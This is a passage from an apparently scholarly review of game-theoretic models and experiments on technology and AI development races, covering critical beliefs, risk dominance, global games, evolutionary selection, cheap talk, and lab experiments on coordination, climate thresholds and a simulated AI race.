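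If the countries can respond to each other, a grim trigger makes caution much easier to sustain. Suppose the interim returns are all equal. A country that breaks the agreement gets the benefit of accelerating alone only if AGI arrives in that round, which happens 10% of the time. After that, its rival accelerates too, and both will incur c when AGI arrives. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 3 instead of 30, and any c above 3 makes caution stable. When c is 20, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the repeated game has both a cautious and a reckless equilibrium.

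Interim returns can reverse this. Let C be 5, D be 7 and F be 8, so that mutual acceleration yields 2 more per round than mutual caution. The cost must now exceed 21.9, so 20 is no longer enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, lasting cooperation is possible as long as C is greater than D, but they do not show that C is greater. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead assumes that firms earn more when both advance quickly, which seems more likely for companies that sell access to their newest systems.

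The RAND model also keeps p the same at either pace, so acceleration affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. If acceleration brought AGI sooner, there would be fewer rounds in which to retaliate. And if both countries in a prisoner's dilemma knew which round would be the last, neither would cooperate in it, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

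### When a laggard deploys too early

In RAND's model, the countries stay equal however the race develops. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets one state fall behind and examines when it will use a technology it does not yet understand. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, with some chance of moving up a level after each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More powerful versions are more likely to win, but a state's newest version is its most dangerous. The same version becomes safer once the state has moved up a level, and at level 3 there is no danger.

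As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster costs both states 1 and losing the race costs e, the enmity between them.

Suppose a laggard at level 1 is otherwise certain to lose, and deploying its basic version would end the race 40% of the time, with an 11% chance of disaster and a 29% chance of victory. Deploying is worthwhile if 0.4e is greater than 0.11, where e is enmity, so enmity must be above 0.275. If the laggard first catches up with a leader at level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% risk of disaster. Tied states will deploy this version if 0.4e is greater than 0.02, which requires enmity above only 0.05.

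This gives three cases. At an enmity of 0.04, both states can wait until the technology is safe. At 0.15, the laggard holds back while it is behind but would deploy if it drew level, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. At 0.5, the laggard gambles at an 11% risk, and the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up. The exact point at which a laggard starts to gamble varies, because a real laggard still has some chance of winning if it waits. But Stafford and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds under a range of conditions, and they also find it with three states. The most dangerous laggard is hostile and close enough to have a real chance, since one that is far behind gives up.

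They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If a state's most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy versions they could otherwise have held back. Further improvements would then reduce the overall risk, because both states would already be deploying those versions.

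This differs from Fudenberg and Koh's result that faster safety progress favours pacing because the two papers describe different kinds of progress. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research moves the line forward, so firms that wait can soon advance without danger. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, safety research reduces the danger of deploying too early. Fudenberg and Koh's model yields a similar result for that kind of progress, since a lower hazard above the line favours racing.

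Stafford and colleagues' model can have several equilibria, and their results describe the one with the least risk. In their calculations, the gap between the safest and the most dangerous equilibrium is widest when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate. In that range, states hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same.

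## Which equilibrium rivals reach, and how expectations tip

Inside the coexistence band, identical rivals facing identical risks can end up either both cautious or both reckless. Roussel and colleagues say the outcome depends on "diplomatic trust and the signaling of intentions". Game theorists have tried to explain it further, starting with how sure a rival must be of the other's caution before being cautious is the better choice.

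### The critical belief

In the basic two-player model, turning reckless gains a rival (w − 1/2)V and adds p1 − p0 to the risk against a cautious opponent, or p2 − p1 against a reckless one. A rival that puts the probability of the other's caution at q therefore expects its own recklessness to add q(p1 − p0) + (1 − q)(p2 − p1) to the risk. Caution is the best choice if this added risk, multiplied by D, is at least as large as the gain. Dividing by V and solving for q gives

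q ≥ [(w − 1/2)/r − (p2 − p1)] / [(p1 − p0) − (p2 − p1)].

The right-hand side is the critical belief, the lowest probability of a cautious rival that makes caution one's own best choice. With the earlier figures (w = 0.8 and risks of 2%, 12% and 17%), it simplifies to 6/r − 1. In the table, the prize is 100.

| r | Advantage of caution if the other is cautious | Advantage of recklessness if the other is reckless | Critical belief |
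|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 3.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 71% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Both rivals do better under mutual caution than mutual recklessness at every ratio in the table. At a ratio of 3.5, each gets 43 if both are cautious and −9.5 if both are reckless. But compared with matching the other's choice, a rival loses 12.5 by being cautious alone and only 5 by being reckless alone, so caution is the better choice only if it is at least 71% sure the other will be cautious.

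Near the critical belief, a small change of opinion can reverse both rivals' choices. Suppose each puts the chance of the other's caution at 73%. Caution then has an expected payoff of 25.5, against 25.2 for recklessness, so both are cautious. If each lowers its estimate to 70%, the payoffs become 23.5 and 23.8, and both are reckless. This three-point drop raises the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 17%. Returning to caution is harder, because once each has seen the other behave recklessly and expects it to continue, its estimate has to rise from near zero to 71% before caution again has the higher expected payoff.

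A change in the stakes can have the same effect without taking the rivals out of the band. Two rivals that are each 60% sure the other will be cautious are themselves cautious at a ratio of 4. If the prize grows by 14%, the ratio falls to 3.5 and both become reckless.

Several figures from earlier models are also critical beliefs, including the three in four that Skyrms's deer hunter needed, the 85% in Tan's game and the 17% for the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's example. In the numerical example of RAND's one-shot model, where accelerating gained 30 and the shared cost was c, the critical belief is 30/c. It is 75% when c is 40 and 0.75% when c is 4,000. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, but when c is 4,000 a country would accelerate only if it were more than 99% sure that the other would.

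The condition for choosing caution is harder to meet when there are more rivals. Suppose one reckless rival is enough to create the full danger, and caution is the better choice only if there is at least an even chance that every rival is cautious. With four rivals who decide independently, each would have to be cautious with a probability of at least about 84%.

### The better outcome and the safer bet

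John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. Payoff dominance picks the equilibrium that every player prefers, which in a stag hunt is mutual caution. Risk dominance asks which equilibrium is safer to bet on. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a rival thought equally likely to do either thing. Setting q at 1/2 in the formula above shows that the cautious equilibrium is risk-dominant when

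r ≥ (2w − 1)/(p2 − p0),

which is 4 in the example. Between 3 and 4, the two criteria conflict. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, on the view that rational players who can all see the better equilibrium will expect one another to choose it. At a ratio of 3.5, that requires each rival to be at least 71% sure that the other reasons in the same way.

If the rivals have different stakes, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each rival would suffer by being the only one to leave it. With one rival at a ratio of 3.5 and the other at 5, the products are 5 × 20 = 100 for caution and 12.5 × 5 = 62.5 for recklessness, so caution is risk-dominant. If both rivals were at 3.5, recklessness would be.

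Risk dominance assumes even odds, a convention for players who know nothing about each other. Rivals in a real race read each other's announcements, hire each other's staff and sometimes spy on each other. A developer with good reason to think its competitor is 90% likely to be reckless should act on that figure, whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant.

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) describes conditions in which players reach the better outcome even when it is not risk-dominant. Two hunters each prepare for stag or hare, glimpse the other's equipment, and may call off the hunt and start again. Suppose one of them nearly always hunts hare but, one time in a hundred, prepares for stag by mistake and goes through with it. If the glimpses are accurate and each restart reduces the hunt's value by 0.1%, a partner who holds out for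 stag can expect 91% of its full value. Settling for hare is then an equilibrium only if a hare is worth nearly as much as a stag. If each restart instead reduces the hunt's value by 1%, holding out yields only 50%.

This works because each hunter can veto the hunt. Kuhle finds that all the original equilibria return if either player can go ahead without the other's consent and lose nothing by it. Developers in a technology race can usually do this.

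### When each rival has its own estimate of the danger

So far, both rivals have known the exact damage-to-prize ratio. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that giving each player a slightly different private estimate of the payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. Such models are called global games. Morris and Shin (2000) explain the argument in *Global Games* with two investors. Each gets θ if both invest, θ − 1 by investing alone, and 0 by not investing. If both know θ, investing is dominant above 1, not investing is dominant below 0, and in between there are two stable equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does. If each sees θ with a small error, no matter how small, each investor invests when their own estimate is above 1/2 and stays out when it is below.

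The same reasoning applies to a race. Suppose each rival forms its own estimate of r, and the two estimates usually differ by a few tenths (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5). A rival whose estimate is below 3 will be reckless whatever it expects. A rival whose estimate is 3.1 knows that the other's may well be below 3, in which case the other will be reckless. At 3.1 the critical belief is 94%, so this doubt is enough to make the first rival reckless too. Both rivals can work this out, so recklessness becomes certain at slightly higher estimates, and so on. Caution is dominant above 6, and the same argument extends it to lower estimates.

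| Round of reasoning | Certainly reckless below | Certainly cautious above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3.38 | 5.39 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.98 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 4.69 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 |

The two sequences meet at 4 because a rival at the dividing line thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. Global games therefore give a reason for the even odds that risk dominance assumes. They also make the outcome worse than it needs to be, because mutual caution is stable from a ratio of 3 but neither rival dares to rely on it until the ratio reaches 4.

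The argument needs a starting point at both low and high ratios, where one choice is best whatever the rival does. Morris and Shin call this condition limit dominance. RAND's model has no such point at high ratios, because mutual recklessness is an equilibrium however great the danger. With weakest-link risk, a w of 0.8 and a 10% chance of catastrophe once anyone is reckless, the critical belief is 3/r, which falls to 50% at a ratio of 6 but never reaches zero. Reasoning up from low estimates still rules out caution at estimates under 6. But no estimate is high enough to make caution best whatever the rival does, so the reasoning cannot start from above, and mutual recklessness survives at any ratio. Private doubts can therefore eliminate caution where it is fragile, but they cannot guarantee it even at high ratios.

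The argument can fail even when it has a starting point. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, note the criticism that uniqueness depends on how precise private information is compared with public information. If both rivals rely mainly on the same published assessment of the danger, their estimates hardly differ and both equilibria return. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, find that several equilibria can also return when people can learn and act over many periods. The conditions for a unique outcome may well not hold in a single race between a few developers who read the same research.

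Public information can also affect rivals more than its content seems to justify. Morris and Shin point to financial markets that react strongly when a central banker repeats something already well known, because each trader learns that the others have heard it too. A public warning about a technology could likewise change what rivals expect of each other, even if they all already believed it.

### Selection by trial and error

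A third group of theories drops the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. In models published in 1993 by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately by Peyton Young, members of a population play the same game repeatedly. They mostly choose what would have done well against recent play, but occasionally they make a mistake. In two-choice games like this one, the population spends almost all its time in the long run at the risk-dominant equilibrium, because leaving it takes more mistakes than leaving the other.

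If 100 cautious developers meet in pairs at a ratio of 3.5, about 29 of them must turn reckless at around the same time before recklessness becomes the better choice for the rest. If all 100 are reckless, about 72 must turn cautious before caution becomes the better choice. Either shift is unlikely to happen by chance, but the shift to recklessness is far more likely. With only two developers, a single mistake can start a move in either direction, so the number of mistakes needed no longer favours either equilibrium. Developers also cannot learn from a race that ends in a catastrophe or a decisive victory.

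Attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium rivals reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) finds that sufficiently risk-seeking learners settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoffs, while sufficiently risk-averse ones settle on the equilibrium whose action has the better worst case. In the race, that action is recklessness. At a ratio of 4, its worst payoff is −18, compared with −28 for caution. A developer that is risk-averse in this sense is therefore more likely to race, because it mainly fears being cautious alone.

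*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies the evolutionary approach to AI. Pairs of developers race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but a developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to imitate others who are doing better. In a short race, where the final prize far outweighs any income along the way, developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe conduct is risk-dominant, and spreads, only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

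Between these two thresholds, which are 33% and 78% when s is 1.5, Han and colleagues see a dilemma that calls for regulation. Their payoffs imply a third threshold between them, at 1 − 1/(2s), where mutual safety becomes stable.

| Chance of disaster (s = 1.5) | Stable outcomes | Better for developers | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
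| 67% to 78% | Safe or unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe or unsafe | Safe | Safe |

The second row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, safe developers who trusted each other would have no reason to change, although random imitation would eventually lead them to unsafe conduct. With five developers in each race, the threshold for safe conduct to spread rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

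In these calculations, only the unsafe developer suffers from a disaster. In the paper's supplement, a disaster can also take some or all of a safe rival's payoff, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same. But a safe developer that has lost the race to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose, so this result does not cover a catastrophe that leaves everyone worse off than if they had never taken part. If a disaster also imposed a loss equal to the prize on each developer, the threshold for safe conduct to spread would fall from 78% to about 47% under the same formulas. In the supplement's long races, where income along the way matters more, sharing the risk makes unsafe conduct more common because being safe no longer protects a developer's own earnings.

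Han and colleagues also argue that when the danger is low, regulators should not discourage unsafe development, since it produces more welfare. They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

The thresholds depend on what a developer receives if it acts safely and loses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race of the same type in which such a developer keeps a small income. If each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, the all-safe and all-unsafe outcomes are both stable when the maximum risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%. Safe conduct is risk-dominant from 66%. Above 92.1%, only safe conduct is stable, whereas Han and colleagues' short race has no such upper limit.

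Who competes with whom also affects how safely developers act. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same game on networks. The results hardly changed when every developer competed with the same number of neighbours, but unsafe conduct became much rarer when a few developers competed with very many others. This gives little reason to expect safer conduct in a race between a handful of leading developers who all compete with one another.

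### Fear of a committed racer

None of these theories requires anyone to prefer recklessness inside the band. But real rivals may suspect that the other side prefers it, because that side wants the prize more or does not believe in the danger. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how such a suspicion can destroy restraint between two states even when both are almost certainly peaceful.

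Each state chooses once whether to build new weapons. Building costs c, which varies by state, and each state knows only its own c. A state gains μ if it builds and its rival does not, and loses d if its rival builds and it does not. A state whose c is below μ always builds. Every other state prefers mutual restraint but would build if it were sure that its rival would.

Suppose c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, d is 10 and μ is 0.1. Only 1.25% of states are then committed to building. But a state with a c of 0.2 will also build, because a 1.25% chance of losing 10 is enough to tip its decision. That raises the share of states that build to 2.8%, which leads states with slightly higher costs to build too, and the share rises to 4.7%, then 7.1%. After 14 rounds of this reasoning, every state builds. The same happens with any share of committed states above zero.

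Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of states with a cost of c or less, F(c) × d must be at least c for every c. This means there must be enough nearly committed states to pass the fear along at each step. If 1.25% of states were committed and all the rest had costs above 5, the fear would stop at the first step. It would also stop if one side's cost were public, because the other side would have no hidden cost to worry about.

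This differs from a global game, where both sides estimate the same danger. In the example, two states with costs of 7 both build, even though restraint would be risk-dominant if each knew the other's cost. The model suits a one-time race between two players better than the evolutionary theories do, because it needs neither repetition nor a population. But it requires both sides to agree on how common each type of rival is, and they may not agree if they have no comparable past race to learn from.

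### When talk helps

Promises seem unlikely to calm such fears. As Robert Aumann pointed out, each player in a stag hunt wants the other to cooperate, even if it plans not to cooperate itself. In the race at a ratio of 4, the other side's caution is worth 70 to a cautious rival and 50 to a reckless one, so either kind of rival has a reason to promise caution. Morris and Shin note that this incentive rules out a fully honest exchange of private estimates, although partly informative talk may still help.

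Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which costless, unenforceable messages prevent most arms races. Each state first announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk", and the states fall into three groups:

- Very tough states call themselves doves and then build anyway.
- Normal states, which have the highest costs, call themselves doves and hold back if the other side says the same.
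- Fairly tough states call themselves hawks. They want above all to match the other side, and this message removes the uncertainty. Two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both build.

When the fairly tough states identify themselves, this interrupts the spread of fear from tougher states to normal ones. A normal state that hears "dove" now knows its rival is either normal or very tough, and it will risk cooperating if very tough states are rare enough.

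In the example above, 78% of states in this equilibrium are normal, 7% are fairly tough and 15% are very tough. Neither side builds in 62% of encounters, compared with none without talk. In another 23%, a very tough state arms against a normal one that trusted it. If μ falls to 0.001, so that only one state in 8,000 is committed, neither side builds in 95% of encounters. Talk therefore works well only when committed racers are very rare, and even then it exposes some trusting states to betrayal. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler's signing of the 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example of an insincere dove.

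In a prisoner's dilemma, messages of this kind still achieve nothing. The result also depends on the model's details. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) presents a related model of distrust between groups. In its basic version, messages are costless and convey nothing, but they become partly informative when sending them has a very small cost.

### Temptation and pre-emption

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, rivals do not know each other's preferences. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), two armed groups instead have slightly different estimates of the value of peace. In each period, either group may launch a surprise attack, and peace continues only if neither does.

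They separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour (RC − CC in the notation of the four games, with CC as the value of lasting peace). The pre-emptive motive is the gain from attacking a neighbour who is also attacking (RR − CR). If both groups know the value of peace exactly, only the predatory motive matters, and peace is possible whenever that motive is not positive. If each group's estimate of that value has even a tiny private error, peace between equals is possible only if the two motives sum to less than zero, which is again the risk-dominance condition. In the race at a ratio of 3.5, the motives are −5 and 12.5, which sum to 7.5, so restraint fails even though neither rival is tempted to exploit the other.

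The distinction changes the usual case for deterrence. More destructive weapons make a surprise attack less attractive, but they may hurt the victim most and so strengthen the pre-emptive motive. The following numbers illustrate this, with lasting peace worth 10:

| Weapons | Attack first | Both attack | Suffer an attack | Sum of the two motives | Peace possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Yes |
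| Medium | 7 | 2 | −3 | 2 | No |
| Nuclear | −18 | −20 | −21 | −27 | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest this could explain why nuclear weapons deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. In the basic race model, greater damage always favours caution, because a catastrophe hurts both sides equally and a larger D weakens both motives. The danger of medium weapons would carry over to this model only if the added harm fell mainly on the side that held back.

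Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. A strong group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a weak one gains little by striking first, so both have less reason to attack pre-emptively. The weaker group must still be able to inflict significant losses on an attacker. In Roussel and colleagues' race, by contrast, inequality narrows the coexistence band.

The groups in this model meet repeatedly and benefit from peace for as long as it lasts, whereas a race may offer only one decision and no such continuing benefit. The model also lacks the upper starting point that global games need, because a group that is certain of being attacked does better by attacking, however valuable peace is. Permanent war is therefore always an equilibrium. Peace is also possible when the two motives add up to less than zero, but only if the groups expect it of each other.

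## What experiments show

Researchers have tested some of these theories by paying people to play coordination games. Each experiment below tests only part of the theory, because none combines a prize for the winner with a catastrophe that harms everyone. The coordination and climate experiments make people depend on each other's care but have no winner, and the simulated AI race leaves out the shared catastrophe.

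### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied a weakest-link game. Crawford (1991) describes the experiment and its results in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each received $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort.

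| Own effort | Lowest in group: 7 | Lowest in group: 4 | Lowest in group: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all the students earn the most if everyone chooses 7. After each round, they normally learned only the lowest choice in the group.

Choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of the students had dropped to an effort of 1, the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free. In the next round 84% chose 7, the highest level, and by the fifth round 96% did. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood that high effort was best for everyone, but they gave it up when they could lose money if someone else chose a lower level.

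Some of the students then played in pairs with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just seen cooperation collapse in the large group. Effort showed no clear trend among those who changed partners every round.

The critical belief explains part of the difference. If players can choose only efforts of 7 or 1, choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 if everyone else chooses 7, and $0.60 less if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose it. A player with one partner needs to be 50% sure of that person, but a player with 14 others who decide independently needs to be about 95% sure of each.

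But the critical belief was the same for fixed and changing pairs, and only the fixed pairs reliably reached the best outcome. Crawford notes that only students in fixed pairs seemed to choose in order to influence what their partner would do later. Leading AI developers also face the same few rivals repeatedly, so they are more like the fixed pairs than the large groups. However, the students could not gain by undercutting each other, so mistrust alone caused the collapse in the large groups. Developers in a race are also tempted to undercut their rivals to win.

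Crawford also describes later experiments by the same team in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. With few exceptions, groups of nine settled within ten rounds on their first-round median, whether high or low. If risk depended on the typical developer instead of the most reckless one, a race that began carefully might therefore stay careful.

### Payoffs and the critical belief

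The students' choices changed sharply when effort became free. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) varied the payoffs of two-player stag hunts more systematically. They measured how likely the other player can be to choose hare before stag stops having the higher expected payoff. This probability is 100% minus the critical belief.

In the main treatment, 70 students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Players got 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare. The other two payoffs varied between games. Students were paid for one randomly chosen game, at $35 per 100 points. The table gives the share of players who chose stag in the last round, with the critical belief in brackets.

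| Payoff for hare when the other plays stag | Lone stag gets 40 | Lone stag gets 30 | Lone stag gets 20 | Lone stag gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |
| 65 | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| 45 | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| 25 | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |

Stag is generally more common when the critical belief is low, but the critical belief does not explain all the variation in players' choices. The share choosing stag was 84% in a game with a critical belief of 44%, but 57% in a game where it was 43%. The main difference between the two games is the loss from choosing stag alone instead of joining the other player in hare, which is 20 points in the first and 50 in the second. In another game, where the loss was again only 20 points, half the players chose stag even though the critical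 belief was 80%. Players seem to have given this loss more weight than it has in the critical belief, which fits Jervis's view that fear of being exploited matters most.

By the same measure, the earlier race example looks more favourable than any of these 16 games. At a damage-to-prize ratio of 3.5, a rival that is cautious alone loses 12.5, about a quarter of the 52.5 that each rival would gain if both switched from reckless to cautious. In the experiment, the equivalent loss was 20 to 50 points, and each player gained only 30 if both switched from hare to stag.

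Dal Bó and colleagues also combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments. Several of the experiments used payoffs with a critical belief of 80%, yet the share of people choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 13% to 71%. This variation seems to arise partly because stag was more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

More people chose stag in two further treatments, where they played only one game per round instead of 16. In the game with a critical belief of 62%, the share choosing stag rose to a high level as players gained experience, compared with only 20% when the same game was one of 16. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that the 16 games were harder to think about, but giving players five options in a single game did not reduce cooperation in the same way.

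Groups playing under identical rules could reach very different outcomes. In the game with a critical belief of 43%, more than 90% of players chose stag in one session, while in another the share fell below 20%. A single race is like a single session, so even a good estimate of the payoffs may not be enough to predict how it ends.

### Messages before play

Players in these experiments could not talk to each other. In *Communication In Coordination Games* (1989, published in 1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let people send non-binding messages before choosing. In their stag hunt, a player who chose stag alone lost four times as much as each player would gain if both moved from hare to stag. Choosing stag therefore paid off on average only if the other player was more than 80% likely to choose it too. The 30 people who played the game for 22 rounds without messages overwhelmingly chose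 hare.

When both players sent messages, play always reached the better equilibrium, but messages from only one player did not ensure this. A sender who announces stag may not know whether the receiver believes it, and the receiver may wonder whether the sender will lose confidence. With two-way messages, each player hears the other's intention. Two-way messages did not keep this advantage in another coordination game that also had a cooperative option, where one-way messages made the better equilibrium more common but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

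This stag hunt was a favourable test of communication because a player who chose hare got the same payoff whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to lie about intending to play hare. A race does create the incentive Aumann pointed out, to make false promises, and experiments on games with that incentive have produced mixed results.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments, members of a group decide how much of their own money to contribute, and if the total falls short of a threshold, a catastrophe causes everyone a large loss.

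Uncertainty about the threshold can change the type of game. Suppose ten players can each contribute up to 20 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and everyone loses 30 if the total falls below a threshold. If the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone contributes 15, nobody will want to contribute less, since even one missing unit triggers the loss. It is also stable for everyone to contribute nothing, because no player can reach 150 alone. The next table shows the effect of one more unit when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range.

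| Location of the threshold | Reduction in the chance of disaster from the last unit | Value to the player who pays | Can enough contributions be stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 100 points | 30 | Yes |
| Between 140 and 160 | 5 points | 1.5 | Yes |
| Between 100 and 200 | 1 point | 0.3 | No |

In the last row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma because each unit costs its contributor 1 and returns only 0.3, although it is worth 3 to the group. With these numbers, the change to a prisoner's dilemma occurs when the range is 30 units wide.

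In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups were almost certain to avoid catastrophe when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Their 2014 follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. In theory, groups would succeed below a critical level of uncertainty and fail above it, and contributions were highly sensitive to uncertainty near that level.

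People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments. Groups' proposals, pledges and contributions were closely related when the threshold was known, but when it was uncertain, people pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged.

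In a technology race, the two kinds of uncertainty are about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much precaution is enough to prevent it. Rivals who are unsure of the damage can use its expected value, and the structure of the game stays the same. If they are unsure how much precaution is enough, cutting a little adds only slightly to the risk but still gains some speed. The cautious equilibrium disappeared for this reason in Armstrong and colleagues' model once teams could reduce safety in small steps. Nobody knows the point at which AI development becomes catastrophic, so the less encouraging climate results seem more relevant. Cooperation would probably be even harder in a race, because cutting precautions can help a team beat its rivals, while players in the climate experiments could only save money by contributing less.

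### People in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company competing for a prize in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step and earned it 1 that round if its rival was also safe, or 0.6 if its rival was unsafe. Unsafe development moved it forward 1.5 steps and earned more, 2.4 against a safe rival or 2 against an unsafe one. Players could see both companies' previous choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

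The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

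Only the winner could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the loser. The risk was therefore private, unlike the shared catastrophe in the race models.

Two of the three treatments fall inside the coexistence band (51.5% to 92.1%) that Domingos and Han calculated for companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. The next table gives the payoffs for such companies, the resulting critical beliefs, and the share of unsafe choices participants made from the second round onwards.

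| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Critical belief | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | None (unsafe is always better) | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% | 56.4% |

Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference, even though the critical belief falls from 68% at the lower risk to 3% at the higher. They added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. People acted unsafely more often in that treatment, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant.

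The coexistence band comes from a calculation with only two strategies, but people in the experiments had more options, which may partly explain their weak response to risk. Against a rival that is always safe, for example, a company can be unsafe once and safe from then on. Over nine rounds with the maximum risk set at 90%, it wins by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for being safe throughout. Domingos and Han confirm that always being safe stops being an equilibrium once players can respond to each other's moves, although starting safe and then copying the rival is an equilibrium at 90%.

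Domingos and Han then did an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, which gives weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The clearest pattern was that people were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had been unsafe in the previous round. For someone who had just been safe and was in an average race position, the coefficient in the fullest model was about 0.6, enough to raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 65%. In a separate registered model, which gave each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to opponents may therefore be due to certain pairs being more reckless from the start.

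The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player was more likely to choose unsafe the further behind they were (a coefficient of about 0.3 per step). This association was barely significant in the fullest model (p = 0.048) and not significant when the model left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). The estimates are reversed for players who had just been unsafe, with those ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not establish causation.

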